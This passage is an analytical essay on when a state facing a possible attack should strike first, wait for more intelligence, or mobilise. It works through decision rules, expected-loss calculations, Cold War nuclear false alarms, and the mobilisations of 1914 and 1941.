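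The American statistician Leonard Savage would have asked for a single probability. His axioms of rational choice imply that a reasonable person acts as if he had a probability for every event, however little he knows. If State A's best single estimate is 42 per cent, it should wait.

Ellsberg's best-known challenge to this was a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You name a colour and win $100 if you draw it. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because if they thought red less likely there, they would have to think black more likely. Ellsberg tried such choices informally on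 economists and statisticians, and many, including Savage himself, stood by their answers after seeing the conflict with the axioms.

Ellsberg concluded that people also care about how good their information is, which he called its ambiguity. He gave "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent" as an example of something likely to seem ambiguous. Later theorists turned this attitude into a formal rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if he had a set of probabilities and judged each option by the worst expected result within that set. Their most distinctive axioms concern mixtures of options:

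- If he is indifferent between two uncertain options, he likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one, because mixing can hedge against not knowing the odds.
- If he prefers one option to another, he still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome.

The theorem gives the worst-case rule a respectable basis, but it doesn't specify which probabilities State A should include. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of probabilities from the person's own preferences. State A would be making an additional assumption if it used every figure its analysts still defended.

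Ellsberg thought the worst case deserved some weight but rarely all of it. He proposed averaging an option's result under the best estimate with its worst result, and giving the best estimate more weight the more confident the decision-maker is in it. If State A gives its estimate of 42 per cent a weight of one quarter, the figure for waiting is 70.5, and striking is just barely better. If it gives the same estimate a weight of three quarters, the figure is 51.5, and it should wait. A follower of Savage would object that the estimate already takes the alarming possibilities into account, so Ellsberg counts them twice. Ellsberg replied that he would back his best guess if he were betting pennies, but when the stakes are high he also wants to know how much he could reasonably expect to lose.

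The smallest-regret rule is also usually credited to Savage. In its original form it ignores probabilities and compares the four outcomes directly. State A would still wait, because its loss from a needless strike is 70 more than from waiting, while its loss from a missed attack is only 30 more than from striking. The rule is based on the idea that a loss nobody could have avoided shouldn't count against a choice. Ellsberg mentions its known flaw, which is that it doesn't rank options consistently. Suppose State A could also launch a massive strike, with a loss of 5 if an attack was coming and 95 if it was not. The greatest regret from waiting would rise to 57, the massive strike's would also be 57, and the original strike's would stay at 50. Adding an option that State A doesn't choose would therefore switch its choice from waiting to the original strike.

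The rules also differ in which analysts' estimates determine the decision. Under the worst-case rule, with State A's losses, only the highest credible estimate matters. State A would still strike if most analysts became much less worried but one credible colleague still said 80 per cent. The smallest-regret rule in effect compares the midpoint of the range with the threshold, so State A would wait if one credible analyst stayed at 20 per cent, even if another was certain that an attack was coming. A new satellite photograph may therefore affect the decision less than the earlier choice of which rule to use and whose estimates to count as reasonable.

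Ellsberg expected that giving weight to the worst case would usually favour the course people were already on, because its risks are familiar. Here the worst-case rule favours striking first, because the table treats the loss from starting a war as known and only the chance of an attack as disputed. Real wars are less predictable. If striking first might bring a loss of anything from 50 to 90, its worst case would be 90 and State A would wait. It would also wait if a mistaken strike meant a loss of 90 and a justified one a loss of 70, since striking would then have an expected loss of 86 when the chance of an attack is at the low end of its range. State A should therefore distrust a worst-case argument for striking unless it has examined the worst case of starting a war as carefully as the worst case of waiting.

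### How far to trust the numbers

The losses are guesses. If a mistaken strike might add between 40 and 100 to State A's losses, and a justified one might reduce them by between 10 and 50, the threshold could lie anywhere between 44 and 91 per cent. This range is still useful, because it shows that State A should not strike at 11 per cent, and probably not at 42, whichever guesses are right. Above that, the answer depends on the guesses. Ellsberg called his own version at most "a machine for asking useful questions". An adviser who wants to strike at 50 per cent can at least say which of the estimated losses he would change.

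Governments may also tend to guess S too low. In *Backfire*, Helfstein (2011) compared centrally planned surprise attacks between 1950 and 1990. The attackers usually caught their victims unprepared, but they rarely achieved their wider aims, and the wars that followed were no less deadly. The fighting was particularly bloody after the most damaging surprises. Helfstein prefers an explanation from prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks when they are trying to recover from a loss. These cases don't show what a preemptive strike would do for State A, because they are surprise attacks in general and because a government that plans a very heavy first blow may already expect a very bloody war. But if S were really 90 instead of 70, State A's threshold would be 90 per cent.

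A president may also be weighing personal losses. A mistaken strike would start a war, but the president could claim that the columns had been about to attack, and few people could prove otherwise. After a surprise attack, everybody would know that the president had waited. If this reduced E to 30 in the president's mind, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent without any change in the danger to the country. RAND found that in 1962 the Kennedy administration feared heavy losses in the coming elections if it looked soft on the Soviet Union. Fear of blame can also discourage a first strike. In the late 1940s, American leaders believed the public would reject a preventive war against the same enemy, and many of them were morally revolted by the idea. Jack Levy, a political scientist, expects a government's motive for preventive war to depend partly on its leaders' attitude to risk and on the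 army's influence in politics.

The formula also leaves out any effect of State A's behaviour on p. State B may become more or less likely to attack because of what it sees State A do.

Leaders who receive a range may not apply any of these rules. In an experiment reported in *Communicating uncertainty in risk descriptions* (2020), 106 students played a commander taking supplies to a region where 20 people were dying every hour. They had to choose between two roads and knew the risk of an ambush on each only as a range. Almost half delayed the decision to get more information, and many did little to limit how long they waited. Students in an invented scenario are weak evidence of how a president would behave, but a president who heard "between 20 and 80 per cent" might well wait for more information too.

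## What delay gains and what it risks

So far State A has had to choose once, between striking now and never striking first. In practice it can wait a day, gather more evidence and then decide. Suppose a new intercept has raised the chance of an attack from 42 to 80 per cent. That is above the 70 per cent threshold, so State A should strike if it has to decide tonight. But a reconnaissance aircraft can photograph State B's forward depots by tomorrow night. Its report will be positive 90 per cent of the time if State B is preparing an attack, and 20 per cent of the time if State B is only holding an exercise.

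### One more day

State A plans to strike if the report is positive and hold back if it is negative, but State B could attack before the report arrives. Let h be the chance that, if State B has planned an attack, it lands within the day. The day can then go in five ways.

| What State B is doing | What happens | Chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing an attack | The attack lands within the day | 0.8h | 100 |
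| Preparing an attack | No attack yet, positive report, State A strikes | 0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − h) = 0.72(1 − h) | 70 |
| Preparing an attack | No attack yet, negative report, State A holds back and is struck later | 0.8 × 0.1 × (1 − h) = 0.08(1 − h) | 100 |
| Exercising | Positive report, State A strikes needlessly | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 70 |
| Exercising | Negative report, nothing happens | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0 |

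Multiplying each loss by its chance and adding them up gives the expected loss from a day's delay:

80h + 50.4(1 − h) + 8(1 − h) + 2.8 = 61.2 + 21.6h

Striking now results in a loss of 70. Delay results in a loss of 61.2 + 21.6h, so it is better if h is below 8.8 / 21.6, or about 41 per cent.

If no attack could land within the day, State A would gain a net 8.8 by delaying. If State B is only exercising, the report would usually spare State A a needless war, a gain of 0.16 × 70, or 11.2. But the report would sometimes miss a real attack, and State A would lose its first-strike advantage, a loss of 0.08 × 30, or 2.4. If every planned attack came within the day, State A would lose 21.6 on average.

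State A has to guess h, and its analysts are worst at judging the date of an attack. But they only need to judge whether h is above or below the limit of 41 per cent, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If they think a planned attack is equally likely to come on any of the next ten days, h is 10 per cent and the expected loss from delay is 63.4. If they think it must come on one of the next three days, h is 33 per cent and State A should still wait for the photographs. It should strike only if they expect the attack within two days.

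The result also depends on the quality of the report. If the report were positive in 45 per cent of exercises instead of 20, the expected loss from delay would start at 64.7 and the limit on h would fall to about 25 per cent. Even a perfect report would not justify waiting if h were above 58 per cent. The calculation understates the case for delay in one respect, because it assumes that State A stops collecting intelligence after a negative report, when it could continue and change its mind again.

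### Irreversible choices

Economists study the same problem in investment. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck imagine a factory that costs $1,600 and will make one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10 per cent interest, building the factory now is worth $600 on average, so the firm would build under the usual rule. But if it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the opportunity is worth $773. Because the firm can't sell the factory again, building now makes sense only if the expected earnings cover both the factory's cost and the value of the lost chance to wait.

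State A cannot undo a strike, but if it waits, it can still strike tomorrow. The value of waiting is the expected loss avoided by keeping this choice open, here 8.8 − 21.6h. This value raises the probability State A should require before it strikes. A day's delay has a lower expected loss than an immediate strike if the starting probability p is below 56 / (59 + 27h). With no risk of an attack during the day (h = 0), this limit is 95 per cent, well above the plain action threshold of 70 per cent.

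### What a rival's first move does to the value of waiting

The limit falls as the chance of an attack within the day rises.

| Chance that a planned attack lands within the day | Probability above which State A should strike without waiting for the report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 41% | 80% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 78% | 70% |

In the last row the value of waiting has gone and State A is back at the simple threshold.

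Models of competing firms can leave less room for waiting. In *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, Hsu and Lambrecht describe a monopolist that can protect its position by patenting a substitute for its own product before a challenger does. The challenger knows everything about the monopolist, but the monopolist doesn't know what the patent would cost the challenger. With no challenger, the monopolist would wait until the market was well past the point where the patent breaks even. With even a slight possibility of a challenge, it patents as soon as doing so would leave it no worse off than if the challenger patented first.

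In State A's case, a 10 per cent risk lowers the limit only from 95 to 91 per cent. The results differ because State A's calculation treats the date of the attack as fixed, whereas the challenger in the model knows when the monopolist will act and moves just before then if that is profitable. If State B wanted to strike first and knew that State A would strike at noon on Thursday, it would attack that morning, so State A would gain little by planning to wait until noon. Hsu and Lambrecht report that earlier work found some value in waiting when neither firm knows the other's costs, because neither can then time its move so precisely. The analogy is limited because the challenger wants the patent, whereas State B may be running an exercise and have no wish to strike first.

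### When to stop looking

State A could ask for a second report after the first, and a third after that. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked for the American military during the Second World War, devised a rule for deciding when to stop gathering evidence, which he set out in *Sequential Analysis* (1947). The military needed to test batches of munitions without using up more than necessary. Wald's method was to check the evidence after testing each item and stop as soon as it was strong enough to accept or reject the batch. On average, this took about half as many items as a fixed-size test with the same error rates.

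The rule keeps a running ratio of how well the evidence fits an attack compared with an exercise. Suppose State A will accept a 5 per cent chance of mistaking an exercise for an attack and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real attack. Wald's upper limit is then 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, and his lower limit is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. The ratio starts at 1. A positive report has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the attack is real and a 20 per cent chance if it is an exercise, so it multiplies the ratio by 4.5. A negative report has a 10 per cent chance if the attack is real and an 80 per cent chance if it is an exercise, so it divides the ratio by 8. Two positive reports bring the ratio to about 20, above the upper limit, and State A concludes that the attack is real. Two negative reports bring it to 1/64, below the lower limit, and State A concludes that it is an exercise. One of each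 leaves the ratio at 0.56, between the limits, so State A keeps looking.

Wald's inspector could safely keep testing because the shells in a batch did not get worse in the meantime and could not cut the test short. State A has to weigh the value of each new report against the risk of being attacked while it waits. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, in which a decision-maker chooses every half day between alerting and waiting, is a version of Wald's problem that includes this risk.

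With State A's losses, and h at 10 per cent a day, one report will usually be enough. A positive report raises the chance of an attack from 80 to 94 per cent, and State A should strike, since the expected harm from another day's delay would now exceed the expected benefit. A negative report lowers the chance to 31 per cent, and State A would then need two positive reports in a row to bring it back above 70 per cent. This assumes that each report is independent of the last.

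### When delay is worthless

*Communicating uncertainty in risk descriptions* gives two conditions under which delay is worthwhile. The losses from waiting must not exceed the gains from a better decision, and the new information must be able to change the choice.

The second condition rules out many reports. If State A initially puts the chance of attack at 11 per cent, a positive report from the aircraft would raise its estimate only to 36 per cent, and it would go on waiting whatever the photographs showed. If State A starts above 95 per cent, even a negative report would leave its estimate over the threshold for striking. The aircraft can affect the decision to strike only if State A starts between about 34 and 95 per cent. It may still be worth sending at 11 per cent, because the report could affect less drastic steps, such as an alert.

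If no new evidence is coming, State A gains nothing by delaying a strike it already thinks justified. Waiting a day and then striking has an expected loss of 70 + 24h, which is never better than striking now. A day without an attack is weak evidence that State B was not about to attack, but with these numbers that evidence is never worth the risk of waiting for it. A president who asks for another day should therefore be able to say what new evidence is expected by the end of it.

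Delay is also worthless if State B's columns move out of reach before the photographs arrive, even if the photographs are perfect. Suppose instead that the columns only begin to spread out, so that a day's delay makes a justified strike less effective and raises its loss from 70 to some higher figure. Even if no attack could come in the meantime, the delay would stop being worthwhile once that figure passed 82. State A should therefore wait only if it would lose no more than 12 of its 30 points of first-strike advantage by doing so.

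People who want to wait can't easily tell whether they meet these conditions. *Communicating uncertainty in risk descriptions* points out that the uncertainty they hope to reduce also prevents them from judging how long they can safely wait.

### Four nuclear false alarms

The shortest recorded delays in which a check established whether an attack was real involved warnings of nuclear missiles. American and Soviet officials had minutes rather than days to decide, and they could not have undone a launch.

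Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A document posting by the National Security Archive, an independent research group in Washington, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles.

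Software that simulated a Soviet attack had passed from a test into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Three command centres had seen the attack on their screens, but all the screens showed the output of one computer system, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single report. The satellites and radars, which were a separate source, detected no attack.

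On 3 June 1980 NORAD's computers reported first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. A 46-cent computer chip had apparently failed and was replacing zeros with twos in a routine message that should have read "000". Bomber crews started their engines. The warning sensors again showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off further action. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had established that the alarm was false, and stayed up for several hours. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the fault returned three days later and some bomber crews started their engines again.

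During one of these alarms, William Odom, a military assistant, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, tells the story in his memoirs. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He decided to wait for a second call before waking Carter. In that call he heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way. A minute before he meant to ring the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. June looks more likely, because 2,200 is the sort of number the faulty chip would have produced.

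The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a worse time. Two years earlier Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. By his own later account, he decided within about five minutes that it was not. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. No missiles arrived. Investigators concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

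On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It looked like a missile from an American submarine that could reach Russia within minutes. It was actually a research rocket sent up to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to his commanders. Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that senior officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, only a few minutes before the deadline for deciding whether to retaliate.

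A working sensor can also leave officials in doubt. In March 1980 American systems correctly detected missile launches near the Kurile Islands, in the Soviet Far East. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that such launches were not unusual, but that one of the missiles might reach Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat, then ended it. In such cases a few more minutes of tracking are often the only check available, as they were in 1995.

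How close these alarms came to causing a war is disputed. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, assured him that human safeguards ruled out any irreversible step. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, cites a Senate committee's findings from that year to dispute the claim that the alarms nearly led to war. NORAD officers told a senator that they had thought the 1979 warning very probably false almost from the start, and none of the American alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to more than precautions. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, counters that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. The record supports both views. The checks worked each time, but there were only a handful of cases, mostly in fairly quiet weeks, and the checks took most of the time available.

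### The same alarm in a crisis

Officials have good reason to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. Suppose that a warning satellite falsely reports a mass attack once a year, the rate that a White House analyst in 1969 expected of a new American system, and that a real attack comes once in a thousand years. The odds that a single alarm is real are then 1 to 1,000. To be 95 per cent sure of an attack, officials would need a second sensor that confirmed fewer than one in 19,000 false alarms. Now suppose that, in a crisis, leaders already put the chance of an attack this week at 10 per cent. The satellite has about a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, so the same alarm would leave them about 85 per cent sure.

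American procedures appear to have made a similar adjustment. In a crisis, a positive indication from one sensor system is enough for a high-confidence warning, according to the sources used for the model in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. Losing a sensor to what looks like enemy action also counts as a positive indication. The reasoning is sound only if leaders have judged the crisis correctly. If they have overestimated the danger by a factor of ten, then after the satellite's report they should put the probability of an attack at about 34 per cent instead of 85. They would also have stopped requiring confirmation from a second sensor, which might have shown them their mistake.

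### Forces that survive a first blow

In the calculation for a day's delay, the 21.6 is 0.72 times State A's first-strike advantage of 30. Anything that reduces this advantage reduces the loss from waiting by the same proportion. If State A halves the advantage by dispersing its aircraft, the 21.6 falls to 10.8. Its threshold for striking also rises to 82 per cent, so at 80 per cent it should wait even if no report is coming.

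Nuclear planners have tried for decades to gain time by deploying weapons that can survive an attack. A submarine at sea can still retaliate a week later, so a president who has submarines doesn't need to decide before the first warhead lands. Leaders must also be able to send orders after an attack. Hermann argues in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles steadied relations partly because it removed American missiles from West Germany. Those missiles could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning. Once they were gone, Soviet leaders had less reason to act on a first report of an attack.

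A state may also discover during a crisis that it has less time than it believed. Hermann describes how leaders may learn only then that important units are out of service or that a plan does not fit the situation. If they conclude that their forces would not survive an attack, waiting suddenly looks dangerous, even though the enemy has done nothing new.

### Launching on warning

Land-based missiles in fixed silos are harder to protect. A government can try to avoid losing them by firing them after its sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead arrives, which is called launching on warning. This differs from preemption because its purpose is retaliation, but if the warning is false, the state that launches has started the war.

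A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach an American silo, and satellites could give nearly that much notice. Papers published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how little of that time might be left for a decision. One industry study of the 1970s allowed 15 minutes just to send, decode and carry out the order, though Blair, who had served as a launch officer, put the crews' part at three minutes at most. A RAND team estimated that missiles would be high in the air seven minutes after the president decided. A missile from a submarine close to the coast would leave even less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes Odom telling Brzezinski that a false report of such a missile off Oregon had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

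Supporters of the option think it makes an attack less likely. Harold Brown argued in 1970 that the Soviet Union would hesitate to attack silos that might be empty when its warheads arrived, and as defence secretary he backed a launch option in the war plan. He conceded that it was not a sure tactic. The RAND team also wanted the ability to launch as a deterrent, but advised against declaring it as a policy. A Reagan administration directive similarly told planners not to rely irrevocably on launching on warning but to leave the Soviet Union uncertain. If this works, it lowers the chance of an attack in State A's calculation, a benefit that the sums above leave out.

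Odom argued against launch on warning in 1979 on military grounds. He did not think the warning systems were good enough to establish that American missiles were under attack. He also objected that the American missiles would be aimed at Soviet silos that had just fired, and that their explosions might destroy American warheads that followed. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, said the policy would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he feared that the vulnerability of the silos might force the United States into it. By one account Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, said he would never launch on warning, even if he had to build 10,000 missiles to make sure enough survived.

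The critics of launch on warning have the better case for any country with enough submarines at sea. Such a country can lose its silos and still retaliate, so a president who waits for confirmation gives up some military effectiveness but keeps the ability to deter. Winnefeld (2019), a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argues in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that presidents should be able to order a delayed response instead of a prompt launch. The Canadian Pugwash Group, a disarmament organisation, expects giving up launch on warning to cut the risk of accidental war between the United States and Russia almost to zero. That seems too optimistic, since a false alarm would still send crews to their bombers, and the other side would see them go. The choice is harder for a country whose missiles are nearly all in silos.

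None of the three largest nuclear powers has ruled out launching on warning of an attack. As a candidate, George W. Bush criticised high alert, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launching under attack, but neither changed the posture. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review stated that the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not rely on it for a credible response. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. China historically kept its forces at low readiness and planned to retaliate after an attack. The Pentagon's recent annual reports on the Chinese military describe hundreds of new silos, better early-warning satellites and a move toward launching on warning, which would require China's government to judge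 a missile warning in minutes.

### The 1974 simulation

Survivable forces give leaders time, but leaders may not use it. In *Counterattack or Delay*, Hermann, Hermann and Cantor (1974) studied a series of simulations in which players made decisions for a nation that received warning of an imminent strategic attack but did not know who was behind it. The players could counterattack or delay. The researchers later analyzed the runs to see which of a wide range of factors helped determine the choice.

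Seven factors appeared important. Three described the nation: whether it had weapons that could survive an attack, its economic strength and its military strength. The other four described its leaders: how tense they thought the world was, how ambiguous they found the situation, how they made decisions and how much self-esteem they had. Hermann and colleagues concluded that stable deterrence in an extreme crisis depends on more than invulnerable weapons.

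This fits the false alarms, in which Brzezinski's choice to wait for another call and Petrov's distrust of a new satellite mattered as much as the hardware. But the simulation is suggestive evidence at best. Its players do not expect to die if they guess wrong. When researchers test many variables, some tend to look important by chance, so a new set of runs would be needed to confirm all seven. The simulation also differs from State A's situation because the attacker is unknown, while State A knows whose columns are on the road. A government that can't tell who is attacking has an extra reason to delay, because it might retaliate against the wrong country.

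## When to mobilise without striking

At a 42 per cent chance of an attack, State A should not bomb the columns, but it has good reason to mobilise, which means calling up reserves and moving them, with their equipment, to where they would fight. Mobilising probably reduces the damage from an enemy attack more than any other step short of striking. However, it is expensive and hard to keep up for long, and State B may mistake it for preparation to attack.

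### What a call-up is worth

Suppose, again using invented figures, that a full call-up would cut State A's loss from being struck from 100 to 75, and that each day of the call-up adds a loss of 0.25 on the same scale. A ten-day call-up then adds a loss of 2.5, but reduces the loss by 25 if an attack comes. State A should order the call-up if the chance of an attack is above 2.5 / 25, or 10 per cent, compared with the 70 per cent it needed to strike first.

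The threshold rises with the time State A expects to wait. It is 40 per cent for a call-up of 40 days, and a call-up of 100 days costs as much as it could ever save. Much of the cost falls outside the army, because the reservists are also drivers, engineers and farmers. Some countries can bear this cost for a long time. In November 1973, the CIA (1973) expected Israel to pay for a long mobilisation largely by cutting investment and consumption, with hardly any need for aid to its civilian economy. But Israel had just been attacked, and people may be less willing to make such sacrifices in response to a disputed warning.

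A call-up might also frighten State B into an attack it had not planned. When the chance of attack is 42 per cent, the ten-day call-up saves a net 8 points on average, so it remains worthwhile unless it has more than about an 18 per cent chance of provoking an otherwise peaceful State B. When the chance of attack is 11 per cent, the call-up saves only a quarter of a point, and a one-in-250 chance of provocation would be enough to rule it out. State A can therefore mobilise openly when the danger is high, but should be much more careful about how a call-up looks when the danger is low.

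Mobilising also raises State A's threshold for a first strike from 70 to 93 per cent, because it reduces the loss from being struck to 75. But the same reservists might make a first strike more effective. If they reduced the loss from a justified strike from 70 to 50, the threshold would be only 74 per cent. A call-up therefore strengthens the case for waiting only if it helps State A's defence more than it helps an attack.

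### When to start

Lead time is how long mobilisation takes, from the order until the troops are ready to fight. The rule for when to begin is simple:

latest safe start = expected time of attack − lead time − margin for error

Suppose State A's analysts expect any attack in ten days, give or take three, and its generals need four days to mobilise, give or take one. With no margin, State A would start on day 6. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 3.2 days (the square root of 3² + 1²). If they also follow a bell curve, State A's chance of being ready in time is as follows.

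| Start of the call-up | Chance of being ready when an attack comes |
|---|---|
| In 6 days | 50% |
| In 4 days | 74% |
| In 2 days | 90% |
| Tomorrow | 94% |
| Today | 97% |

Each extra day of mobilisation adds 0.25 to State A's losses. Being ready reduces its losses by 25 if an attack comes, or by 10.5 on average at a 42 per cent chance of attack. An extra day is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of being ready by more than 0.25 / 10.5, or 2.4 percentage points. Starting today instead of tomorrow raises that chance by nearly 3 points, so State A should start today, even though its best estimate gives it six days to spare.

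The margin also has to cover mistakes about the lead time. Generals usually know how long a call-up takes in an exercise, but not how long it will take on a holiday or with the railways under attack. The budget has to cover a late attack too. Many attacks in Grabo's sample came late, so even a state that correctly learned the enemy's date may have to keep its reservists under arms for longer than it planned.

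Often nobody can tell State A's generals when an attack would come. They can then compare how long State B needs to prepare an attack with how long they need to mobilise. If State B could attack within four days of deciding to, and State A needs four days to mobilise, State A can't wait for that decision before mobilising. This is close to Copple's proposal to base plans on the rival's posture and readiness. The drawback is that a rival who keeps his army permanently ready would keep State A permanently mobilised, which it can't sustain.

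### Partial call-ups and quieter steps

State A doesn't have to call up everybody. Suppose a fifth of its reservists, mainly air-defence crews, engineers and tank crews, would provide 15 of the 25 points of benefit for a fifth of the cost. Ten days of this partial call-up would cost 0.5 and be worthwhile at any probability above about 3 per cent. The other four fifths would add 10 points for a further 2, so calling them up as well would be worthwhile only above 20 per cent. At 11 per cent, the full call-up would be slightly better than calling up nobody, but State A would do better to call up only the specialists.

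If the army has planned only for a full call-up, an improvised partial one may block the railways or strip units of men they will need later. State A should therefore plan the partial call-up in peacetime.

State A can also choose steps that State B is less likely to notice or fear. The table shows that being hard to notice is different from being unthreatening.

| Step | Typical lead time | How visible it is | Whether it helps State A attack |
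|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel leave and check call-up lists | Hours | Barely | A little |
| Disperse aircraft and air defences | Hours to a day | Satellites may see it | Mostly not |
| Recall specialists for "training" | Days | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Mine and block roads on its own side | Days | Plainly | No, it gets in the way |
| Announce a general call-up | Days to weeks | Everybody sees it | Yes |
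| Move tanks and bridging equipment forward | Days | Plainly | Yes, a great deal |

Secrecy protects State A less well than choosing measures that are clearly defensive. If State B discovers a hidden call-up, it may reasonably wonder why State A hid it. A minefield on State A's own side of the border is hard to misread as preparation for an attack, even if State B photographs it every day.

### July 1914

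In July 1914 Russia needed weeks longer than Germany to assemble its army, because it had long distances to cover and relatively few railways. By the rule above, it had to start early. Germany planned to use those weeks to defeat France before turning east, so every day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not left Germany less time to do this.

Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, after the murder of the heir to its throne, and on the 28th it declared war. Russia had begun preparatory measures on the 26th. On the 29th the tsar approved a general mobilisation, then replaced it that evening with a partial one directed at Austria-Hungary. His generals objected that they had no workable plan for this and that it would disrupt a general mobilisation later. He gave way and ordered general mobilisation on the 30th. Germany demanded on the 31st that Russia stop within twelve hours,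 and on 1 August it mobilised and declared war on Russia.

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result a "war by timetable". On this view, the diplomats might have found a settlement if the armies' schedules had not overtaken them. In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) reopen the question and disagree sharply. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian who has long doubted Taylor's account, points out that none of the continental powers gave much thought to the terms of a settlement. He also argues that diplomacy could not have been separated from the approach to war, because only the danger of war gave governments a reason to compromise. He still thinks the order of events matters. In his view, the Germans were reacting to Russian moves more than their critics admit, and the Russians knew the risk they were taking.

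Dale Copeland, a political scientist, replies that the order of the mobilisations is a distraction. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because this might be its last chance to fight before Russia grew too strong, whereas France and Russia mobilised because they correctly expected war within days. The historian Stephen Schuker largely agrees. Jack Levy, writing in the early 1990s, gave more weight to a German miscalculation. He argued that German leaders preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, and a negotiated peace to a world war, but long counted on Britain to stay out.

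Waiting would have gained Russia very little if Copeland is right. On Trachtenberg's account, there might have been more time for bargaining if Russia had moved more slowly, though nobody had a bargain ready. In either case, the timetables seem to explain the speed of the final week better than they explain why governments accepted the risk of war.

The armies' plans still made things worse. Russian troops could have mobilised and stood on their own soil for weeks, and the tsar promised the Kaiser that they would not attack while talks continued. The German plan required troops to enter Luxembourg and Belgium almost at once, so for Germany mobilising and attacking were practically the same decision. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defender, as Van Evera (1984) describes, but Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win quickly, and this belief encouraged such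 plans. A government that holds it will see little use in mobilising an army without attacking.

### June 1941

Stalin's generals had learned from 1914 that mobilisation meant war. Boris Shaposhnikov, a former head of the Soviet general staff, had argued this in a well-known book of the 1920s. By the spring of 1941 Germany was moving some three million men toward the Soviet border, and its aircraft were photographing Soviet positions. Betts recounts that Stalin believed he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that Germany might find provocative.

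Stalin did take some quieter steps that spring. The Soviet Union called up around 800,000 reservists under cover of training and began moving armies west from the interior. But Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the general staff, later said that Stalin refused in mid-June to put the border troops on full alert because that would mean war. Stalin approved a warning order only late on 21 June. Commanders were to man their positions and disperse their aircraft before dawn, but not to respond to provocations. The order left Moscow after midnight, and many units had not received it when the attack began before sunrise.

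By the official Soviet count, the air force lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day of the German invasion in 1941, most of them on the ground. The navy's commander, Nikolai Kuznetsov, had raised his fleets' readiness in the preceding days, and by his own account he lost no ships in the first raids. The Germans were aiming mainly at the army and the airfields, so the higher alert may explain only part of the difference.

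Restraint cannot avert an attack that the enemy has firmly decided on, and Stalin never allowed enough for that possibility. Hitler had ordered preparations for the invasion in December 1940. Stalin's reasoning was not foolish in general, since restraint might have helped if Germany had been undecided or had been massing troops to extract concessions, and some of his advisers did expect an ultimatum first. But he also treated all precautions as equally provocative, even though some, such as parking fighters under trees, would have given Germany very little to object to.

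### Israel in 1973

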